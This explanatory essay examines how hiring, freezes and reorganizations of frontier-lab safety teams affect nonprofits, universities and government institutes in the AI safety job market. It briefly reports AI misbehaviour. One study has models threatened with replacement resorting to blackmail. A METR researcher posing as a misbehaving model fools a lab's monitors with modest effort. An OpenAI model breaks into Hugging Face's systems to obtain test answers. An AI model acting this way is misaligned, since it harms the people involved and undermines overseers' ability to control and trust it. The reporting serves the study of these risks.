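# How Growth, Hiring Freezes and Reorganizations of AI Lab Safety Teams Affect the Safety Job Market

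## Lab safety teams and how their hiring affects other employers

The AI safety job market consists of paid jobs whose main purpose is AI safety and the people who hold or seek them. AI safety means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Some of these jobs are at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Many are at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and those companies have far more money than the other employers. When one of them doubles its safety staff, stops hiring or breaks up a team, it affects the other employers too.

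A frontier lab, or just a lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A California law enacted in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess their models under it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They therefore need staff to do the safety work the law requires.

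### What lab safety staff do

A safety team is any group in a lab whose main job is to study, measure or reduce harm from the lab's models, whatever the lab calls the group.

Alignment researchers try to make a model reliably do what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Research*, an overview of the company's teams, states the goal as ensuring that future models remain "helpful, honest, and harmless". Google DeepMind's main alignment group is its AGI Safety and Alignment Team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of task). The team used to avoid Google's then-current Gemini models because it thought they were a poor guide to future risks. It now works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

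Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model. Part of this work is basic science, but some of it ends up in products. Shah and Farquhar's colleagues helped add probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to Google's defenses against misuse.

Safety teams also test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team for this (a red team plays the attacker). Other staff build safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and training methods that stop a model from giving such help or doing damage on its own. The tasks in OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* include reviewing real incidents in which AI agents went wrong and turning them into signals for training.

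Policy staff deal with governments. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes their job as telling policymakers and civil society what the company is seeing at the frontier. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes research that is close to policy but more technical, in which staff measure how the company's model Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another.

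In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say their team's access to frontier models, knowledge of how Google made them and a lot of computing power makes possible research that would be hard to do anywhere else. They are recruiting, but they also concede that some of the team's research ideas are better pursued outside. Their case is strongest for work on live products. MATS Research, which trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that labs have separate tracks for research staff, who try out new ideas, and implementation staff, who turn those ideas into production systems. Implementation staff have to fix harmful output without making the model worse at coding or at following instructions, and nobody can study that work from outside.

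Labs fill the implementation posts largely with their own engineers, so a lab can expand its safety staff without advertising a job or hiring anyone away from another safety employer.

Labs also employ safety staff outside their safety teams. Two years ago the AGI Safety and Alignment Team did much of Google's work on severe risks from frontier models. Shah and Farquhar now describe that work as spread over "a huge number of teams across Google", so counting only the named team would miss most of the growth.

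### The other employers

Independent safety organizations are the nonprofits, university groups and government institutes that work on AI safety outside the labs. Examples include METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do; the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley; and the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Companies that sell safety work, such as the interpretability startup Goodfire, account for fewer safety jobs, as do funders such as Coefficient Giving, whose grants pay many of the nonprofits' salaries.

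Zurek (2026), *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, is the best source on what each kind of employer looks for. It sorts AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

| Kind of employer | Postings | Skills most often sought |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
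| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

Anthropic accounts for 253 of the lab postings, and the UK AI Security Institute for 215 of those from public institutions. These figures don't show how many people each kind of employer has. More than half of the 3,654 postings fall into none of the four groups, because Zurek classified only organizations she could place by simple rules and left out many small companies. The table does show that labs and nonprofits are looking for only some of the same people. Nonprofits face strong competition from labs for researchers who can also write good software, but little for outreach specialists.

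All of these employers draw on the same training programs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish safety research fellowships that year. Most of them are junior. Senior researchers who can supervise them are scarce, and MATS Research found that this scarcity, more than money, limits how many juniors a technical organization can take on. A nonprofit that loses one senior researcher may therefore have to hire several fewer juniors.

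### Headcount, open posts, structure and departures

News reports about lab safety teams often run together four different things.

Headcount is the number of people in safety posts on a given date. It rises with hires and transfers from other parts of the company, and falls with departures and transfers out. Full-time equivalent (FTE) counts working time instead of people, so two people who each spend half their working week on safety make one FTE.

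In a hiring freeze, an employer opens few or no new posts. Headcount holds steady if the employer still replaces people who leave; otherwise the team shrinks with every resignation, without management having to announce a cut. Some employers limit hiring in this way without calling it a freeze. A few of the larger organizations MATS Research spoke to had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

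Job postings are a rough measure of actual jobs. Zurek points out that employers fill many jobs in closed rounds, and that one posting may cover several hires, or several postings may cover one hire. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight safety organizations on June 17, 2026, about four of which (6%) were within reach of early-career applicants. Because much senior hiring is never advertised publicly, the actual share of senior jobs is probably even higher.

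Job advertisements at least show whether a lab will consider someone who has not held a safety post before. For its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* post, OpenAI looks for two or more years in AI safety and offers $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. For its Agent Safety post, it requires no safety experience and offers a higher range, $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity.

A reorganization changes which teams exist or whom they report to. It may leave the number of staff exactly where it was.

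A departure is one person leaving the employer for any reason, while a move to another team in the same company is a transfer. A departure's effect on the field depends on where the person goes next, which is often a competitor. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes how Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, the startup she had co-founded, and was reported within days to be rejoining OpenAI.

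Suppose a lab disbands its 25-person safety team and moves ten members to the group that trains models, eight to security and seven to product development. A headline announcing the end of the safety team would be accurate, but all 25 people would still have safety jobs at the lab, and no nonprofit would have gained an applicant.

Now suppose that the company leaves the team in place, but 13 of its 25 members resign over the year and a hiring freeze prevents management from replacing them. The team keeps its name, web page and place on the organization chart, but it has only 12 people, and 13 experienced researchers are looking for work or already have it elsewhere. If management had replaced all 13, the year-end headcount would again be 25 and would not reflect the turnover, even if half of the replacements had come from nonprofits.

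Abolishing the team may also have reduced the lab's safety work. If the team's 25 former members now spend half their time on ordinary product work, the lab has gone from 25 FTE of safety work to 12.5 with no change in headcount, about the same loss as from the 13 resignations. Much of the argument over reorganizations is about how much safety work reassigned staff still do, a figure outsiders hardly ever see.

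OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, is a real case similar to the invented one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the handover is undisputed and nobody appears to have lost a job, so the disagreement is about structure. Earlier that month, Stan (2026) had reported both a reorganization and a departure in the headline *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Neither event determines how many people at OpenAI work on safety.

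In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles public policy and lobbying. People inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models, which could happen even if nobody lost a job.

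### How a lab's decision reaches other employers

Labs most obviously affect other safety employers by hiring their staff away from nonprofits, universities and government institutes. If a lab instead hires someone new to the field, no other safety employer loses anyone.

When a lab hires someone from another employer, it leaves a post open there. That employer may fill the post by recruiting from a third, which then has a vacancy of its own, and so on. Economists call this a vacancy chain. A lab can also leave a nonprofit's post empty by hiring the candidate the nonprofit was about to choose.

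Lab salaries influence even people who never apply to a lab, because they know roughly what they could earn there. A nonprofit can respond by raising salaries, which means fewer positions if its budget is fixed, or by relying on candidates who care less about money.

Labs also influence which skills are in demand. People train for the jobs they expect to find, and training programs want their graduates to get hired. If the labs mostly want engineers who can work in a large production codebase, policy institutes may have fewer candidates trained for their work a few years later.

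Layoffs and resignations at labs make experienced safety staff available to other employers, but those employers benefit only if the people leaving want to stay in safety and someone has the money and an open position at the right time. A hiring freeze has a similar but milder effect, because people who would have joined a lab apply elsewhere.

Finally, changes to lab safety teams can affect whether people apply for safety jobs. A physicist or lawyer considering a move into AI safety will look at whether the labs are expanding, and a well-publicized breakup of a team may put her off even if everyone on it kept their job.

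### Three views of the effects

One view is that growth in lab safety teams enlarges the safety job market. Labs fund jobs that nobody else would, and they bring in and train newcomers, some of whom later take their experience to other employers. On this view, a nonprofit that loses a researcher to a lab this year is still better off in the long run, because the pool it recruits from keeps growing.

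The opposing view is that labs hire people whom other employers need. An employer with money can create a post in a week, but a researcher able to lead a team takes years to develop, so for now the staff labs gain are mostly staff that other employers lose. Both views could be right if labs increase the supply of junior staff while reducing the number of senior staff available to other employers.

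In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Some people think that when a lab dissolves a safety team, it does less safety work and its safety staff lose the independence to object to a product launch. Others think that safety staff achieve more when they sit with the people who build the models, and that a separate team is easy to ignore.

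## The case that lab growth enlarges the safety job market

The case for the growth of lab safety teams is that labs can use their money, computing power and access to unreleased models to create safety jobs that nobody else could fund. Some of the people they train go on to work elsewhere. The jobs are also well paid and easy to find out about, so they attract people from other fields who would never have applied to a small nonprofit.

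There is good evidence that labs have created safety jobs. There is much less about how many people they have trained for anyone else.

### What labs can pay for

DeepMind has had a safety team since 2016. By February 2025, Google may have spent about as much on DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team as Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), one of the field's main funders, had spent on all technical safety research. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, compared the two amounts in Google DeepMind's hiring call that month and wasn't sure which was larger. His comparison was rough, based on a skim of the funder's grants. He left out its $55 million for a policy center and $30 million for OpenAI, since neither was mainly for technical research, and he also left out Google's other safety-related teams.

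Shah also wrote that none of his team's projects were short of computing power and that he didn't expect this to change, whereas few nonprofits have enough for all their projects.

Labs can also give safety researchers access to internal systems, which outside organizations cannot buy. Shah and Farquhar describe working with Google's security teams to build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally. They also test models with honeypots, situations that give a model a chance to do something harmful, and base these on real deployments so that the model is less likely to detect the test. Shah and Farquhar think it plausible that nobody else would have done much of their team's recent work. That seems right, at least for the internal monitors, because a nonprofit that hired the same engineers would still have no internal agents to monitor.

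Plenty of other safety research doesn't need a lab. Shah used to think his team should do whatever seemed most important, since it had hired such good people. By 2025 he wanted it to concentrate on research that Google would eventually use, or that needed a lab's computing power, models or confidential knowledge, and he was more likely to steer other ideas toward outside collaborators. If labs keep to that division of labor, most of their new posts will be ones that nonprofits could not have offered. But nonprofits can still lose candidates to those posts, because an engineer who builds monitors for Google could have built tests for METR.

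Shah said his team was far shorter of people than of computing power. He guessed that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to about 25%, would be about ten times as valuable as increasing computing power by the same percentage. Above that, he warned, a team can grow so fast that another hire makes things worse. A new post at a lab adds to the total amount of safety work only if the person who fills it wasn't already doing equally useful safety work.

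### How fast the teams have grown

Google DeepMind has published the clearest growth figures. According to its August 2024 update, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. That is about 90% growth in roughly 20 months.

The absolute numbers are small. Asked how big the team was, one of the writers said any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excludes people working on present-day safety or on robustness to attacks. It implies that the team had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and then gained 14 to 24. Losing that many researchers would matter to a single nonprofit, but it is not a large number of jobs for a company of Google's size. Shah and Farquhar gave no growth figure in their 2026 update, and by then much of the work on severe risks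 had moved to other teams anyway.

Anthropic has grown much faster, though almost all the public numbers are for the whole company. It began with people who already worked in the field. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him, according to Contrary Research. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by the end of the year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By November 2024 it had about 950. Amodei said then that it had deliberately slowed hiring to keep standards up.

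These totals include salespeople, lawyers and the engineers who make the models more capable, so we can't use them to work out how many safety jobs there were. Anthropic does not appear to have published a headcount for its alignment, interpretability or safeguards teams between its founding and late 2026. Its website lists its research teams and how many articles each has published, but gives no staff numbers.

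Only a few hints remain. In *Team Manager, Interpretability*, a job advertisement from around April 2024, Anthropic called the interpretability team "fast-growing" and said it had three subteams, which was too many for one manager. Two years later, the team had no openings for managers but was still adding engineers and scientists, according to Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026). The team later changed its priorities, in December 2026.

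The alignment side gained a new team in May 2024, when Jan Leike arrived from OpenAI to work on supervising models more capable than their supervisors and on automating alignment research. There is even less information about growth on the safeguards side.

The most useful estimate comes from Shah, who works for a competitor of Anthropic. In early 2025 he thought that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI's had been about the same size as Google DeepMind's before people began to leave. Zurek's count of 253 Anthropic postings in three years also suggests a lot of hiring. But Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, thought that the safety staff of all these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

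The labs have certainly added safety jobs, probably hundreds. Nobody outside the labs can say exactly how many, or how many of these employees would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere.

### Fellowships and mentoring

Labs also pay people to learn safety research without hiring them. The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot that planned to support 10 to 15 people for six months. Anthropic has since shortened the program to four months, and by the second half of 2026 it counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

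Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor who proposed it. Fellows aim to publish their work, usually as a paper, and more than 65% have done so. In one project, fellows found that a model with a preference for owls can pass it on to a second model through sequences of numbers alone, provided both started from the same base model. In another, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them, and models from several labs resorted to blackmail. These projects contribute to the field regardless of who employs the fellows afterward.

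OpenAI later started its own version, the Safety Fellowship, which it announced in April 2026 as a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or at a shared office in Berkeley, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI didn't announce the number of places. The first fellows are still working on their projects, so nobody knows yet where they will work afterward.

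The table compares the two with the autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS, an independent nonprofit. Anthropic's pay is from *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago notice for graduate students.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay in the United States | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | API credits, amount not announced |
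| MATS | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 a month |

An Anthropic fellow gets about $67,000 over four months, or about $17,000 a month, which is more than three times MATS's monthly cash stipend. MATS also provides housing and meals, which closes part of the gap.

The labs contribute mainly money and their researchers' time to these fellowships. Anthropic's fellows mainly use openly available models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's get no access to internal systems, so the argument about unreleased models doesn't apply to the fellowships. A nonprofit with a big enough grant and enough senior researchers could run the same program, though many of those researchers work at labs.

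OpenAI says it puts research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of credentials, and accepts people from fields such as social science and cybersecurity. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, and it has had successful fellows from physics and mathematics. This is some of the best evidence that labs bring new people into AI safety. However, Anthropic also looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time role, so its program is partly a long job trial.

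Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have gone on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. At that rate, 200 fellows would yield about 70 hires, more than Google DeepMind's whole safety team in 2024 by the broadest count. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows to work on safety at other organizations but doesn't give a number, and the argument depends on that number. If most of the remaining 130 went to nonprofits, universities and government institutes, the program would benefit those employers greatly. If most went to other labs or back to their old careers, the program would still produce good papers but would otherwise serve mainly as recruitment.

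The total may also overstate the number of people doing safety research. According to Anthropic's *Join our team*, the program now has separate tracks for AI security and for machine learning systems and performance, and someone on the performance track may not be doing any safety research.

Google DeepMind helps outsiders less formally. In the year to February 2025, about ten members of Shah's team supervised around 50 external researchers, about as many people as the team employed. Those researchers produced about 25 papers. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar counted more than 70 pieces of outside work that the team had advised on over two years. The team has also released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools that outside researchers can use to study the internals of Google's open Gemma 3 models without joining Google.

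This kind of help eases the shortage of senior supervisors that MATS Research found. A senior researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a lab can still spend some of her week supervising people elsewhere, and MATS relies on mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. She will probably supervise fewer people than when it was her main job, and she can stop whenever her employer needs her for something else.

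Farquhar and Shah are pleased that many of the team's alumni now work full-time in safety, at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and "more". Three of the four named employers are labs. The unnamed ones could include nonprofits that hire alumni steadily, but the list is weak support for the idea that labs train people for everyone else.

Labs are also open to newcomers for permanent jobs. Shah told applicants in 2025 that he didn't expect them to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts about alignment, and that research engineers didn't need a doctorate. In 2026 he and Farquhar asked people with no relevant job experience to explain why they wanted to switch. Anthropic's interpretability team has told applicants that most of its members had earlier careers in fields such as physics, biology and software engineering. A physicist who has never heard of METR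 has probably heard of Google, and a salaried job there is easier to explain to family than a six-month grant.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team studying questions such as how soon AI might transform the world and how badly that might go. He left for Anthropic at the end of October 2025 and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), which is unusually frank about the arguments against going.

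He was joining to help write the document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. He thought this work suited his background and could matter a great deal as models become more capable than people. He also wanted to see frontier AI development up close after years of writing about it from a distance. He admitted that the work might not address what he saw as the main danger, which is that models could disobey even a well-written document.

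Carlsmith also defended safety work at labs more generally. He argued that labs are well placed to do alignment research on the most capable models and publish it, to share credible evidence that their models are dangerous, and to support regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this probably outweighed its part in speeding up the race to build advanced AI. But he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do them when the commercial cost would be high.

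None of this is an argument that labs enlarge the field. Carlsmith was an experienced person moving from one safety employer to another, which is what critics of lab hiring complain about. He listed this complaint among his own concerns. He worried that Anthropic might already be taking too much of the safety community's talent, that its staff might come to think alike, and that people elsewhere might hesitate to criticize a company where their friends work or where they hope to work. He also worried that some of its researchers might do more good if they were more spread out, and that if the company went wrong, a large part of the field would go wrong with it. Carlsmith had no rebuttal to most of this. He thought his job was worth more at Anthropic than anywhere else, saw some benefit in having many like-minded colleagues, and accepted that he was making the concentration worse.

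Carlsmith pictured the AI industry without Anthropic and liked it less than the real one, but he added in a footnote that doing this exercise properly requires picturing what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Estimating how much a lab enlarges the safety job market requires the same comparison. If a lab employs 50 safety researchers and 30 of them would otherwise have been at universities and nonprofits, the lab has added 20 people to the field and moved the other 30.

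Carlsmith writes a lot in public, so before he joined Anthropic he negotiated over what he could say. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes about his work there. On other subjects, including AI, he can write what he likes if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company, and he keeps its communications staff informally updated on his plans. He still expected to face unofficial pressure from colleagues, to learn things he had to keep confidential, and to have readers treat his views on AI differently because a lab employed him. If he found he couldn't write as he wanted to, he would take that as a strong reason to leave. Most new hires don't have the standing to negotiate terms like these, so his arrangement is weak evidence of how freely lab staff in general can speak.

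Carlsmith conceded that money was another risk, because people get used to a salary and someone who owns shares in a lab loses money when the lab puts safety ahead of sales. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall. When a reader objected that someone in his role shouldn't hold equity at all, he replied that he planned to accept it for now, partly to donate some of it and partly for his own freedom and security, and that he might give it up later. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares to charity, and one employee reported a three-to-one match on up to half of an early employee's equity, so lab equity could one day pay for many nonprofit jobs.

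Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He still concluded that some people worried about AI should work there. In October 2026, however, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged such people to leave the frontier labs.

### Safety staff as a selling point

A lab has selfish reasons to employ safety researchers. Companies that buy AI agents don't want ones that a stranger can hijack, so safeguards help sell the product. A good reputation also helps with hiring, as much for the engineers who make models more capable as for safety specialists. If safety staff mainly help their employer win the race to build more capable AI, expanding safety teams could make the world more dangerous even as it creates jobs.

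The reporting supports at least the part about hiring. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. Within weeks he had a nearly identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that a lab's safety record was becoming a factor in the competition for researchers, when some pay packages reportedly reached $10 million. She named Anthropic as the main beneficiary so far. One famous case is weak evidence, and Leike was already a safety researcher, but Anthropic's founders had earlier left OpenAI over similar fears that it was putting commerce first.

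The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* repeated a report that, by mid-2026, Amodei was worried that new hires were coming for the money and not the mission. People online found this funny because Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other lab. The article also argued that once every lab can offer millions, mission is the only thing left to compete on. Interviewers at Anthropic reportedly check whether candidates are frightened enough of the technology. If so, a newcomer who applies because of the company's reputation for safety may well end up building its products, which would not add anyone to the safety job market.

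On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic also tells investors that its legal structure is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility".

Shah has answered the charge that labs fund safety teams for show, whether to ward off regulation or to attract talent and money from people worried about AI. He pointed out that DeepMind's founders were already interested in the safety of advanced AI in 2010, when hardly anyone worked on it and being associated with it hurt one's prospects. That is a fair reply about DeepMind's origins, but it doesn't explain why Google funds the team today. Shah himself accepted that some people at the company don't take safety seriously and that more urgent business pushes it aside.

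An employer's motive may not matter much to a job seeker at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* noted that OpenAI publicized its fellowship on social media hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. Even if the timing was deliberate, the fellows still have a stipend, a mentor and time to do research until February. But a lab that pays for safety work for the publicity has less reason to keep paying once public attention fades.

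## The case that lab hiring takes staff that other safety employers need

Critics of lab hiring argue that labs can outbid almost everyone for senior safety researchers, who are scarce and take a long time to train. If labs hire enough of them, the organizations that are supposed to check the labs' safety claims won't have the staff to do it.

The argument depends mostly on that last step. A researcher who leaves a university for a lab may well publish the same papers there. But an outside audit of a lab has to be done by people the lab doesn't employ.

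### The people that outside checks would need

Lawmakers increasingly want such audits. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law under which third parties will check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A stricter bill in Massachusetts would require annual audits, plus independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If it covered five labs, they would need about 15 risk evaluations and five audits a year.

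Irwin (2026) writes in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff a system of independent AI audits, and that training more may take longer than many people realize. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser, whose nonprofit AVERI designs standards for AI audits, thought a concerted effort could solve the problem. Two members of Congress are writing a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while independent auditors build up their staff.

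METR's recent work shows why the skills are rare. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also have read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A lab would want to hire someone with those skills to build its monitors.

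### METR's shortage of staff

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. In August 2026 she told Business Insider that the biggest constraint on AI safety research was people, not money. METR had 35 staff and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes wanted a team many times larger and said METR could raise the money for it, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. He wanted the whole field to be ten times bigger.

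METR had 35 people and was getting requests for help from governments, companies and even religious groups when Business Insider visited its office. That day, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. In June, METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model later involved in the break-in, and had told OpenAI before the model's release that it cheated repeatedly. After the break-in, OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help investigate.

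In an earlier fundraising post, from before April 2026, Barnes wrote that METR had to compete directly with labs for staff, and that fundraising partly limited its recruiting because AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing". By August she was no longer worried about money. If she was right both times, donors solved METR's money problem and it still couldn't find the people it needed, as critics of lab hiring would predict. But she was also recruiting, which gave her a reason to stress how badly METR needed applicants.

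METR's own reports make the shortage look less severe. METR had about 20 people in November 2024, when it advertised for its first dedicated recruiter (*Technical Recruiter*), and it grew by about 75% in less than two years. That is slower than Google DeepMind's safety team grew in 2023 and 2024, but still substantial. METR told its supporters that strong interest from candidates had let it hire excellent researchers between March and June 2026. Its examples were people from top PhD programs, infrastructure contractors who became full-time staff, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit.

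So METR can hire, but not fast enough to become several times its size. None of its examples is an experienced safety researcher, which fits the view that the shortage is of senior people. But a short paragraph written for donors is weak evidence. METR also hires people other safety employers might want. Besides the nonprofit founder, it hired Ajeya Cotra, who wrote its May risk report, from Coefficient Giving. If lab hiring hurts other employers by taking their senior staff, METR's hiring does similar harm on a smaller scale.

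### Pay at labs and elsewhere

Job advertisements show how closely METR has had to follow the labs. Anthropic advertised for alignment engineers in 2024 (*Research Engineer, Alignment Science*) and for nearly the same job in 2026 (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*). Over the same period, METR advertised for research and engineering staff who test models.

| Employer | Date of advertisement | Annual salary |
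|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $280,000–$600,000 |
| METR | November 2025 | $257,795–$450,885 |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000, plus equity |
| METR | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |

In 2024, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised salary range was 56% above METR's and the top was 43% above. By 2026, the gap at the bottom had shrunk to 23% and the gap at the top had disappeared. METR was also open to paying "much higher" salaries to very experienced and exceptional researchers. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top labs, and the advertisements support this. METR's salaries also compare well with what OpenAI offers for its Frontier Risk Mitigations post.

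Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that METR's pay was close to AI companies' but came without equity. Outsiders can't tell how much equity a new safety hire at Anthropic gets, and its value depends on a stock market listing that hasn't happened yet. But for someone who joined a lab a few years ago, equity could easily be worth more than the salary, and a nonprofit can't match it.

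If all 35 of METR's staff were researchers paid at the middle of the advertised range, their pay would total $10.5 million a year at 2024 rates and $13.8 million at 2026 rates. A nonprofit with a fixed budget would have had to employ about eight fewer researchers to pay the higher rates. METR apparently raised the money instead. A less famous nonprofit might not be able to, and even METR's donors could have given the extra $3.3 million to another organization.

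Labs raise these costs even when they aren't trying to hire from nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reported in August that huge pay packages had elite researchers switching between rival labs at "dizzying speed". An analysis by the data company Zeki Data showed OpenAI and Anthropic gaining from these moves and Google DeepMind losing. The article covered AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety, but many safety researchers have the same skills. When OpenAI and Anthropic bid against each other for an engineer, METR therefore has to pay more for a similar one.

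The UK AI Security Institute faces a much larger gap in pay. It expected most offers for one post, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, to fall between £65,000 and £145,000. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which adds at most £42,000 to a £145,000 offer. The total is still about £63,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range, before counting any equity.

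People do accept the lower pay, since AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Some of them presumably value public service, or would rather not work for a company building the technology they're worried about. Some may still leave for higher pay once they have children or a mortgage, and a government employer usually has less freedom than METR to match an outside offer.

### Documented moves into labs

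Labs have hired experienced safety people from nonprofits. Carlsmith's move from Coefficient Giving is the best-documented case. Some of these hires now run lab teams. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was one of the first organizations to study AI alignment.

The clearest university example is Sam Bowman, who led an alignment research group at New York University before he went to Anthropic. The group had closed by the end of 2024. Hiring a professor can end a university group because the group often depends on that professor's grants, reputation and willingness to supervise, whereas a company that loses a manager usually appoints another and keeps the team.

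The evidence that labs take staff from government institutes is weaker. In September 2026 openDemocracy criticized Matt Clifford, who had advised the British government on AI, for joining Anthropic. Clifford's contacts could be useful to a company that wants public contracts, but he wasn't a safety researcher. Public examples of researchers moving from the UK AI Security Institute to a lab are hard to find, though junior staff can change jobs without anyone reporting it.

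The institute's best-known staff moves were from labs to the institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving called the institute his favorite job to date, but said he was leaving for family reasons and would start a new nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. His is the institute's most visible departure, and he didn't leave for a lab, even though labs in London pay far more than the institute.

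Many of Anthropic's experienced safety researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those hires didn't take anyone directly from independent organizations such as METR or from universities, but they could still have started vacancy chains that reached a nonprofit.

### Professors who leave for industry

Anthropic is now recruiting academics more directly. In November 2026 it opened a round of its Residency, a paid research placement of six weeks to six months, to professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers. Residents earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or £265,000 to £375,000 in London, and don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic (2026) wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time afterward, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere".

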